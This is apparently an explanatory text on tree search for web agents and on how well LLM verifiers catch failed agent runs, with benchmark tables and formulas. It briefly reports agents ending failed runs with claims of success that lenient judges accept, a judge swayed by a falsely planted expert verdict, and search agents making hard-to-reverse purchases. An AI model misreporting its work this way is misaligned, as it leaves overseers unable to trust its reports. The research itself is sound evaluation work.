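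| Visit | Page | Score on joining the frontier | Success / on track / failure | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search results | – | 0 / 12 / 8 | 0.30 |
| 2 | First case | 0.30 | 0 / 16 / 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | First case in the cart | 0.40 | 5 / 0 / 15 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Full description of the first case | 0.40 | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Results sorted by price | 0.30 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Cheapest opaque case | 0.50 | 1 / 19 / 0 | 0.525 |
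| 7 | Cheapest opaque case in the cart | 0.525 | 19 / 0 / 1 | 0.95 |

The agent proposes two actions from the search results, opening the first case or sorting by price, and both resulting pages join the frontier at 0.30. The search opens the first case, which scores 0.40. Its two follow-up pages join the frontier at 0.40, ahead of the sorted list, but both score only 0.25 when visited. The sorted list now ranks highest in the frontier, so the system resets the shop, repeats the search query and sorts the results. Two visits later, the score passes the threshold and the search stops.

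An agent without search would probably have stopped at the page from visit 3, with the wrong case in the cart. The search recovered because most of the judgements of that page were negative. If 19 of the 20 had been positive, the search would have ended there, before reaching the sorted list. An unfinished page can hardly score above 0.5 on this scale, so a wrongly accepted purchase scores higher than every promising page that still needs work.

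The inherited scores also delayed the search of the right branch. If the system had scored both pages as soon as it found them, it would have ranked the sorted list (0.50) above the first case (0.40). But with five proposals per page, it would have had to visit five pages before each choice, and most of these visits would have required a reset.

### What best-first search gained in 2024

Koh and colleagues ran the search on all the tasks of both web benchmarks, with agents built on GPT-4o and on the open model Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters:

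| Success rate | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Llama 3 | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena, Llama 3 | 7.6% | 10.1% |

Search let GPT-4o complete about 68 more tasks on VisualWebArena and 34 more on WebArena. GPT-4o both proposed the actions and judged the pages, so the gain did not come from a stronger model. The agents in the table could take only five actions, but longer runs would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o without search reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena when allowed 30 actions. Llama 3 gained more on VisualWebArena, but GPT-4o judged its pages, so part of its gain comes from a better-informed verifier.

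One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first item, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it abandoned several routes before finding one to the second item.

On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues varied the size of the tree. The success rate was 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a budget of five pages and 37.0% with the full 20. They also varied the depth and the number of proposals:

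| Depth | 3 proposals | 5 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | – | 35.5% |
| 5 | – | 37.0% |

Looking one step ahead at five options gives 7.5 points of the 12.5-point gain. Increasing the search depth from two to five adds only two points, or four tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing options rather than planning further ahead. This may be partly because an agent limited to five actions can't finish many of the long tasks. Tasks that take a person four to nine actions benefited most, with success rising from 12.7% to 22.2%.

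These results are now dated. In 2025, Andrade and colleagues found that a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed 45% of VisualWebArena tasks without any search, although their repairs to the benchmark's scripts may account for part of the difference from earlier scores. On WebArena, Koh and colleagues list agents without tree search that reached up to 45.7%, mostly through better instructions and better ways of presenting the page to the model. The earlier results are good evidence that search helped the agents of 2024, which usually failed, but an agent whose first idea is usually right has less to gain from search.

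### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search doesn't revise a page's score once it has one. If the value function overrates a page, the untried pages below it keep the inflated score, however badly their siblings turn out. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method known from programs that play Go, uses the results of finished attempts to correct earlier estimates. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it to language-model agents under the name LATS. Each round has six operations:

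1. Selection: starting from the root, the search moves to the most promising child at each level until it reaches a state it has not expanded.
2. Expansion: the agent proposes several actions, usually five, and the system executes each of them.
3. Evaluation: a value function scores the new states.
4. Simulation: the search continues from the highest-scoring state, expanding and scoring as it goes, until the attempt ends.
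5. Backpropagation: the final reward updates the value of every state on the path.
6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong, and the agent and the value function read this in later rounds.

A search that always picked the child with the highest value might never return to an option that had one unlucky result. Selection therefore uses a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which adds a bonus for states with few visits:

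$$\text{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, $N(p)$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $w$ determines how much exploration counts. To take invented numbers, suppose the search has passed through the results page ten times. It opened the first case eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and sorted the list twice, with an average of 0.4. With $w = 1$, the two scores are

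$$0.6 + \sqrt{\ln 10 / 8} \approx 1.14 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 + \sqrt{\ln 10 / 2} \approx 1.47$$

The search sorts the list again, although sorting has a lower average. If this attempt succeeds with a reward of 1, the average for sorting rises to $(2 \times 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.6$. If sorting keeps failing, its average stays low and its bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search goes back to the first case.

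In a Go program, a trained network supplies the early estimates. LATS prompts the language model instead and combines its score with a measure of how often the agent proposes the same action:

$$V(s) = \lambda\, \text{LM}(s) + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{SC}(s)$$

$\text{LM}(s)$ is the score the model gives after seeing the result of the action. $\text{SC}(s)$ is the self-consistency term, based on the observation that actions a model proposes repeatedly tend to be better. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Self-consistency would not help in the phone case, where the action the agent proposes most often is the wrong one.

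The tests include 50 tasks from WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million real products. A purchase there earns a score for the share of the requested attributes that it meets, and it counts as a success only if it meets all of them. The ordinary agent follows ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning and actions. All the agents use GPT-3.5:

| WebShop, 50 tasks | Average score | Success rate |
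|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 53.8 | 28% |
| ReAct, best of 30 attempts | 59.1 | 32% |
| Reflexion (retries with written self-criticism) | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS, 30 attempts | 75.9 | 38% |

LATS improves the score a lot, but it succeeds on only three more tasks than 30 independent attempts do. It also receives the true reward whenever an attempt ends and stops as soon as one succeeds. A user's agent has no such reward and would have to buy a product to end an attempt.

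But the search depends on more than this reward. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the system again reveals whether an answer is right. LATS answered 63% correctly, and the best-of-many version of ReAct answered 38%. When Zhou and colleagues removed the language model's score from the value function, LATS fell to 37%. Nearly all of its advantage over repeated attempts therefore depended on a verifier guiding the search.

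Programming is a fairer test because trying another solution does no harm. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, LATS had the model write its own tests and used the share of them that a solution passed as the reward. LATS had no access to the real tests until it had chosen its final answer. With GPT-3.5, it solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 56.9% for ReAct and 68.1% for Reflexion.

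Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks for language models consist only of text, so a system can return to any earlier step by copying the text up to that step. They concede that other environments may not allow this.

### Agent Q

A search during the run has to start again for every task. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) also use the search trees to train the agent, so that it needs less searching later. They had noticed that an agent trained on WebShop had a familiar fault, nearly always choosing the best match on the first page of results and hardly ever opening the next.

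Agent Q runs MCTS on websites with a critic that scores actions before they are executed. At each page, the agent proposes several actions, and the critic, which uses the same base model, picks the one most likely to help. The system removes that action and asks the critic again until all the actions are ranked. Choosing the best of five clicks may be easier for a model than deciding whether one click deserves 0.6 or 0.7. The ranking guides which new actions the search explores, and later choices follow a formula much like UCT. Each attempt runs to the end and is scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, and this result updates the averages for the actions along the path.

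Every explored action now has two values. The average result $\tilde{Q}$ is the share of attempts through the action that succeeded, and $\hat{Q}$ comes from the critic's ranking. Agent Q mixes them:

$$Q(h, a) = \alpha\, \tilde{Q}(h, a) + (1 - \alpha)\, \hat{Q}(h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's record of its past actions and the current page. The average is unreliable after only a few attempts, while the critic's ranking is available immediately but may be wrong. For example, suppose three of the four attempts that sorted the list succeeded, and one of the five attempts that clicked the first case did. The critic ranks sorting first, which counts as 1, and the click third, which counts as 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, sorting gets $(0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875$ and the click gets $(0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35$.

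If two actions on the same page differ by more than a set threshold, they form a preference pair. Training then uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward during the update, only pairs with a preferred action $a^w$ and a rejected one $a^l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid h)}\right)$$

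$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the update, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. Putta and colleagues prove that if the preferences follow the true action values, this training leads to the policy

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\big(Q(h, a)/\beta\big)$$

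In the example, suppose the old model clicked the first case 60% of the time and sorted 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the difference of 0.525 multiplies the odds of sorting against clicking by $e^{2.1} \approx 8.2$, so sorting would become about 1.4 times as likely as clicking. The theorem supports the design but doesn't guarantee this result, because the mixed values only estimate the true ones.

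Putta and colleagues tested the method on 1,087 WebShop tasks and on the live restaurant-booking site OpenTable:

| Success rate | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned on successful runs | 31.3% | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole runs | 37.5% or 40.6% | 71.8% |
| Agent Q, no search during the run | 0.9 points above DPO | 81.7% |
| Search with a model not trained by Agent Q | 48.4% | 84.3% |
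| Agent Q with search | 50.5% | 95.4% |

On WebShop, searching during the run helped far more than training on preference pairs, whichever of the paper's two DPO figures is used. Search raised the starting model's score by about 20 points, while the pairs added less than one point to ordinary DPO's. The final score of 50.5% is about level with the average person's 50.0%.

Training helped more on OpenTable, where a task takes about 14 steps, twice as many as on WebShop. Putta and colleagues report that success rose from 18.6% to 81.7%. Fine-tuning on 600 successful runs accounted for 48.6 of these 63 points, and later training on preference pairs added the other 14.5, which is still a substantial gain. Without the critic's ranking in the mixed value, success fell from 81.7% to 75.2%, so judging single actions helped on these longer tasks.

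Unlike the WebShop results, the OpenTable results have the weakness that no script could check the bookings. Instead, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, judged each run from the final screenshot and the list of actions. The same kind of verdict supplied the training reward. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent clicked to complete the reservation, so a search that runs many attempts to the end may make many bookings. Putta and colleagues warn that the agent could make hard-to-reverse mistakes during its search, particularly with payments and email.

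### Learning the value of an action

Prompting a large model for every score takes a lot of compute. Koh and colleagues' search needs up to 400 judgements per decision, 20 for each of 20 pages. A developer can instead search during training, record how each branch ended, and teach a smaller model to predict those outcomes. During the task, the smaller model only has to rank the agent's proposed actions.

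Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, train such a model in three stages. An agent first learns to imitate expert runs. It then explores each training task in a tree, where only the final states have a reward. To limit the cost, the tree branches only in the first few steps, and the search stops expanding branches that have ended with no reward. The system passes the rewards back up the tree:

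$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to more distant rewards, and the maximum is over the next actions in the tree. Finally, QNet, a language model with an added numerical output, learns to predict these values from the state and the action. On a new task, the agent proposes several actions at each step and executes the one QNet rates highest, without backtracking.

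Taking the maximum makes these values more optimistic than the averages in MCTS. Suppose one action on the results page leads to four endings with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another leads to four endings with rewards of 0.8 each. Without discounting, the first action is worth 1 by the maximum and 0.25 by the average, while the second is worth 0.8 by either. The maximum is the better guide if the agent will choose well later on, which QNet is meant to help it do, but not if the single success was luck. When Lin and colleagues used each method to select runs for further training, the maximum did better.

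Their main experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as both the agent and QNet. SciWorld simulates school science experiments in text, and ALFWorld household chores. The results are average rewards out of 100:

| | WebShop | SciWorld, new tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six runs | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| Preference training on whole runs | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
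| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

The six-run baseline had an advantage over QLASS, because the benchmark's true reward was used to pick the best of the six runs, while QLASS had no access to this reward during the test. On WebShop, QLASS also scored higher with about 240,000 tokens per task than the best-of-several method did with 400,000. But its gains over preference training are small on WebShop and SciWorld, and large only on ALFWorld.

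In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a lettuce and put it on the countertop. An agent trained only by imitation did this and then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. At the decisive step, QNet gave a very high value to cooling the lettuce and only 0.10 to closing the fridge.

*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) describes a similar method that trains its value model on preference pairs from MCTS. It reports relative improvements of 103% on WebShop and 75% on HotPotQA for the small model Phi-3-mini, which then outperformed GPT-4o-mini. The value model also worked with agents other than the one it was built for, so a developer could train it once and use it to steer a commercial model whose weights they can't access.

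### Learning values without a reward

Both of these methods learn from true rewards, which benchmarks provide but most websites do not. Mendes and Ritter's self-taught lookahead instead trains a value model to score states using only the model's own scores from one step later.

The idea is that pages near the end of a task are easier to judge. A model may not know what to make of a results page, but it can see more clearly whether a product page shows an opaque case at a low price. During training, the system therefore visits the pages that follow a state $s$ and takes the best of their scores as the new target for $s$:

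$$y_s = \gamma \max_{a} V_k(T(s, a))$$

$V_k$ is the current value model. The next version, $V_{k+1}$, learns to write down the best action, the page it leads to and the reason for that page's score before giving the value $y_s$. When it later judges an unfamiliar page, it describes the likely next step instead of clicking through to it as the search did, then bases its score on that description.

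Training took only 50 WebShop tasks, which yielded about 1,500 examples. Mendes and Ritter then replaced the tree with a greedy search, which compares the available options at each step and commits to the best. These are the success rates on 500 other WebShop tasks, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded:

| Value model | GPT-3.5 agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 26.4% | 25.8% |
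| The same model after self-taught lookahead | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

The small model matched GPT-4o as a judge for the GPT-4o agent and came within four points of it for the other agent. Both agents' average scores were slightly higher with the small model than with GPT-4o. At the prices Mendes and Ritter used, search with the small model cost a tenth as much as greedy search with GPT-4o as the judge and 1/37 as much as LATS. On the 50 tasks Zhou and colleagues used, search with the small model solved 23 (46%) and LATS solved 19 (38%).

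Most of the improvement came from the written explanations. In a separate comparison, training on the new values alone raised the success rate from 30% to 34%, and adding the next step and the reasons raised it to 42%. A second round of training gave no further improvement on WebShop because the model had trouble predicting two steps ahead.

With no outside reward, nothing corrects the value model if it scores the wrong endings too highly. If it overrates product pages that match the description but cost too much, the lookahead carries this error back into the score for the results page. A method trained on true rewards can do better. Mendes and Ritter list Agent Q's 50.5% as the strongest result on WebShop, and they class both Agent Q and LATS as methods that use the benchmark's reward.

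Searching without the reward is also safer. LATS has to click "Buy Now" to score a purchase, and it may do so up to 30 times per task. Self-taught lookahead compares its options without buying anything, and it visits about half as many pages.

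## Does the verifier notice when the agent fails?

Feedback, training and search all depend on a verifier that detects failure. If an agent buys an overpriced phone case and the verifier accepts the purchase, the agent gets no warning, training makes the same purchase more likely, and a search stops at the wrong page.

Andrade and colleagues measured how often verifiers miss failures. They collected about 1,300 finished runs, 910 from VisualWebArena and the rest from OSWorld, and had models from at least 13 families, by their count, label each one. The benchmarks' scripts, which they had repaired for VisualWebArena, supplied the truth. The agents had succeeded in 47% of the VisualWebArena runs and 22% of the OSWorld runs. Some of the results for both benchmarks together are:

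| Verifier | Accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 96% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60% | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 65% | 93% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 81% | 86% | 78% |

All the models recognised most successes, but the weakest caught only a third of the failures, and even GPT-5 missed more than a fifth. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias. Models favouring their own work can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT, Qwen and Llama models had no part in producing the runs.

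In one run, the agent had to find the location of a listing with a Black Friday logo. It answered on the first page without opening any listing, and happened to be right. The verifier praised the agent for giving the location shown on the product page, which the agent had never visited.

### How good averages hide missed failures

A developer who looks only at the TPR (recall) would choose Flash-Lite over GPT-5. Accuracy is a better guide, but it depends on the mix of successful and failed runs. On OSWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a TPR of 97% and an accuracy of 71%, yet it accepted 37% of the failures. Rejecting every run would have been 78% accurate.

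Failures are also much easier to spot in long runs. Averaged over three models, verifiers caught 89% of the failures in OSWorld runs of more than 30 steps but only 41% in runs of up to ten steps. Nearly all the long runs had failed, often because the agent had opened irrelevant applications or deleted files. Long runs made up about 40% of the sample, so they considerably raised the overall share of failures caught.

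Weak agents also make a verifier look better. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the verifier, caught 63% of the failures of agents built on the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A better agent's failed runs look more like successes, so a verifier that did well on older agents may miss more of the failures of newer ones.

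For training data, the most useful figure is the share of accepted runs that are real successes, known as precision. If $s$ is the agent's success rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot s}{\text{TPR} \cdot s + (1 - \text{TNR})(1 - s)}$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 runs, using the rates that Andrade and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stricter verifier is the one from their experiments with feedback during the run:

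| | TPR | TNR | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, ordinary | 90% | 47% | 423 | 281 | 60% |
| VisualWebArena, stricter | 84% | 71% | 395 | 154 | 72% |
| OSWorld, ordinary | 97% | 63% | 213 | 289 | 42% |
| OSWorld, stricter | 92% | 81% | 202 | 148 | 58% |

Four in ten of the VisualWebArena runs that the ordinary verifier accepts are failures. Both verifiers have better error rates on OSWorld, but their precision is lower there because the agent fails more often. This makes precision hard to compare across benchmarks. Experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent runs for *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which ranks judges by precision. On its VisualWebArena runs, Andrade and colleagues' ordinary verifier reached 73% precision, better than almost all earlier judges, even though it misses about half of a stronger agent's failures.

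If the two rates are known, a developer can at least correct the total. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of agents that handle transactions over several turns, recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator for this purpose. With $a$ as the share of runs that the verifier accepts, it gives

$$s = \frac{a + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

The ordinary verifier accepts 70.4% of the VisualWebArena runs, so the estimate is $(0.704 + 0.47 - 1)/0.37 \approx 47\%$, which matches the true success rate. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the rates. If the developer believed the TNR was 55%, the estimate would be 56%. The correction also doesn't show which accepted runs failed, and training and feedback require that information.

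### Voting, reasoning and finer scales

Asking a model several times and taking the most frequent answer often helps on maths problems. Andrade and colleagues tried this with eight verdicts per run, but it raised the true negative rate (TNR) on VisualWebArena only from 47% to 48%.

Voting amplifies the answer a model already tends to give. Suppose a verifier labels one failed run a failure 70% of the time and another only 30% of the time. With nine independent verdicts, the majority is right about 90% of the time for the first run and 10% for the second, so the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. For the failed VisualWebArena runs, the average chance of a correct verdict was 48%, so voting could do little to change overall accuracy.

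Minority verdicts are still informative, because two rejections out of eight are a bad sign when a verifier accepts most runs unanimously. Andrade and colleagues used 605 runs with known outcomes to learn how many accepting verdicts a run needed to be a likely success. This adjustment raised the TNR from 41% to 68% on the remaining runs but lowered the TPR from 92% to 77%. It also requires several hundred correct labels, which developers who use a model as the verifier usually don't have. Asking for a confidence score from 1 to 10 didn't avoid the problem, because about three quarters of the runs received a score at the very top of the scale. A similar adjustment then raised the TNR only from 37% to 40%.

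Reasoning helps unevenly. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step raised its TNR on VisualWebArena from 44% to 47%, and turning on its built-in reasoning raised it to 55%. For the large Qwen3 model, built-in reasoning added only two points over both benchmarks. Reasoning falls short partly because a model can find a fault and then excuse it. When an agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket, one verifier wrote that the agent had not compared prices and that its claim to have found the cheapest was misleading. The verifier then marked the run as a success because the agent had put a red blanket in the cart.

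That verifier had written instructions for judging web tasks, including a warning about agents that skip a necessary sorting step. The instructions raised the true negative rate to 53% but lowered the true positive rate from 90% to 83%. Adding a third label helped more. The ordinary verifier caught 36% of the failures when it could choose only "success" or "failure", and 47% when it could also choose "partial success", which counts as a rejection. Finer scales did not clearly improve the results further, and the models rarely chose "uncertain" when it was available.

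More specific criteria may work better. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several applications, the judge checks a list of intermediate results for each task. On 518 of these checkpoints, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the errors occurred when a window covered the relevant part of the screen. But somebody has to prepare a checklist for every task.

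### Self-grounded verification

Andrade and colleagues call the stricter verifier's method self-grounded verification. It takes two calls to the model:

1. The model receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page. It describes how people usually carry out such a task.
2. The model receives this description together with the full run, and judges the run.

If $M$ stands for the model, $s_1$ for the first state and $k$ for the description, the two steps are

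$$k = M(q, s_1), \qquad r = M(q, \tau, k)$$

In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped. The ordinary verifier reported that the agent had completed all the necessary steps. In the first call of the new method, the model wrote that a shopper would sort the products by price, check the pictures for the word and go to the checkout. With this list in its context, the same model detected that the agent had neither sorted the results nor checked the packaging.

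The model clearly knew how to shop, but it caught more failures when it described the usual way to do the task in a separate call before judging the run. When Andrade and colleagues asked for the description and the verdict in one call, the true negative rate (TNR) on VisualWebArena was only 49%. Splitting nearly the same prompt into two calls raised it to 67%, and a prompt written for the first step raised it to 71%. Their explanation is that a model that already has the run in its context tends to describe whatever the agent did as the usual way to do the task.

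The method raised the TNR of every model they tested, at some cost in TPR:

| Both benchmarks | TPR before | TPR after | TNR before | TNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 90% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 92% | 40% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 85% | 78% | 87% |

The description doesn't have to be very good. Gemini 2.5 Flash still caught 68% to 69% of the VisualWebArena failures when a weaker model wrote the description or when it contained random noise. Combining descriptions from three model families raised this to 76%. Letting the ordinary verifier search the web instead did not help.

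In 1,000 VisualWebArena runs, the change makes Gemini 2.5 Flash catch about 127 more failures and reject 28 more successes. Some of these rejections are defensible. For example, the canvas-print agent bought the cheapest print only by luck.

Most of the remaining errors seem to come from poor vision. In one run, the verifier detected that the agent had stopped before submitting a required comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted the red keys in a picture and was writing in the wrong place. A model reminded to count the keys by a description of the usual procedure can still miscount them.

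### Faults in the oracle scripts

These rates are accurate only if the scripts that define success are. Before Andrade and colleagues repaired VisualWebArena, some scripts were too strict because they enforced requirements that the task didn't state. For example, an agent that found the right item could fail because it hadn't opened the item's own page. Other scripts were too lenient. In tasks that asked for a page with a certain picture, an image classifier checked every picture on the page and often mistook an unrelated thumbnail for the target.

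In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that the scripts of five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. The researchers concluded that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%), because the agent had done the task in 16 runs and the task was broken in the other seven.

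| | Runs marked as failures | Real successes | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Dong and colleagues found no errors in WorkArena, whose scripts check the records of a business application. Their samples were small, and they looked only at recorded failures, so they couldn't find runs that the scripts had wrongly accepted.

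Wrong failures make a verifier look more lenient than it is, since accepting such a run counts as a mistake. The size of this effect can be estimated. Suppose 14% of the recorded OSWorld failures are really successes, as in this audit, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts 97% of them, as it does other successes. Its measured TNR of 63% would then correspond to a true TNR of about

$$\frac{0.63 - 0.14 \times 0.03}{0.86} \approx 73\%$$

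So the scripts may explain part of the measured bias on OSWorld, but the verifier would still accept more than a quarter of the real failures.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) gives a similar example with a judge that picks the best of several runs. On 159 OSWorld tasks where the choice mattered, the judge's pick matched the scripts' results 78.4% of the time. After people inspected the cases where the two differed, the figure rose to 92.8%. But the inspection could only raise this figure, because nobody rechecked the tasks where the two matched.

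A carefully written script can still judge an agent's work more accurately than a model can. In *OpenComputer* (2026), human annotators judged 120 desktop runs. The hard-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model-based judge matched it on 95. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, for example, the screenshot looks almost right, but a script that reads the file finds the error. A judge that can open the application itself, like VeriCUA's, should have some of the same advantage.

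### Newer verifiers against human labels

Human labels avoid the scripts' faults, and Rosset and colleagues used them to compare three verifiers of web agents. Two are established. The WebVoyager verifier reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge first picks out the key points of the task and the most relevant screenshots. Both originally used older OpenAI models, so Rosset and colleagues also ran them with the newer GPT-5.2. The third is their own, the Universal Verifier. The table converts their error rates into TPR and TNR for the final outcome:

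| | 140 runs, in-house labels: TPR | TNR | 106 runs, outside labels: TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 76% | 55% | 88% | 40% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 56% | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% | 78% | 88% | 60% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43% | 93% | 71% | 74% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 99% | 69% | 92% |

With the older models, the established verifiers accepted 22% to 60% of the failures. On the in-house set, switching to GPT-5.2 nearly eliminated these wrong acceptances but led to wrong rejections, with WebJudge rejecting 57% of the successes. A newer model may therefore be stricter without being much better at telling success from failure. On the in-house set, the Universal Verifier had lower rates of both errors than WebJudge with the same model, and it had by far the fewest wrong acceptances on both sets. It still rejected nearly a third of the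 successes.

The design of Rosset and colleagues' verifier supports the idea behind self-grounded verification. In an early version, one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, and the criteria tended to fit what the agent had done. The criteria are therefore now written from the task alone. The system then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run with and without the screenshots, which makes claims the agent made up easier to spot. Verifying a typical run with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls. All the labelled runs came from Fara-7B, a small agent, so it is unclear how well the verifier would catch a stronger agent's subtler failures.

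Human annotators can be lenient too. After the outside annotators had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators then changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly, and the annotator accepted the result until the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same list. The verifier had rejected 62% of the runs that annotators first judged successful, but 35% of those they judged successful after seeing its reasoning. Some of its apparent strictness therefore came from annotators' mistakes, although a confident explanation could also persuade people to change a correct verdict.

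Newer models are still lenient verifiers. In July 2026, *OSReward* compared judges of computer-use agents and found that a large group accepted almost everything, while a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter. Accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common mistake and made up two thirds of all errors. The verdicts depended much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success was especially likely to pass. The agent's account can't be the whole explanation, because Andrade and colleagues left the agent's reasoning out of the verifier's input and still found the bias.

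*CUAAudit* (2026) found that models judged runs on macOS much more accurately than runs on Windows or Linux, where they disagreed with each other more. Using a model trained to operate computers as the judge may not help, since *CUARewardBench* (2025) found that general vision-language models judged computer-use runs better.

### Rejecting good work

Excessive rejection also occurs outside computer use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports judges that were too lenient and too strict in practical use. They gave too much credit to code with tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the program ran. But one judge also failed an agent that had correctly flagged a revenue target as an invalid clause in a services contract, because the answer lacked an expected phrase. The human reviewer agreed with the agent that the clause did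 not belong there, but for a different reason. The agent said the contractor couldn't control revenue, while the reviewer said such targets belong in another type of contract.

A verifier may also reject good work because someone has told it to expect a failure. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that inspect the agent's work themselves. In one task, the agent successfully sorted 21 files into folders, but one judge's prompt falsely claimed that an expert had found the run to be a failure. The judge checked the folders and confirmed that the agent had moved all the files. It still scored the run at 45%, based on a reading of the instructions that it called "debatable". Giving a verifier tools to collect evidence does not ensure that its verdict follows from that evidence. If several verifiers judge the same run, it is therefore safer to hide their verdicts from one another until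 all have finished.

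## Does a correct warning help the agent?

Researchers disagree about how often an agent can use a verifier's warning to finish the task. Andrade and colleagues reject the agent's work during the run and send it back with an explanation. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) argue that interruptions often ruin runs that were going well. For agents that respond poorly to correction, they recommend running several attempts without interruption and choosing the best one afterwards.

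### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues at the company Writer trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict at each step whether a run would fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labeled with how its run ended. On new tasks, the critic reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the critic assigns a higher risk to a random example from a failing run than to one from a successful run.

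When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. "Append" let the action stand and added a short warning that the action might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per run. Both methods ran with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities rescaled to make them less overconfident, giving four versions.

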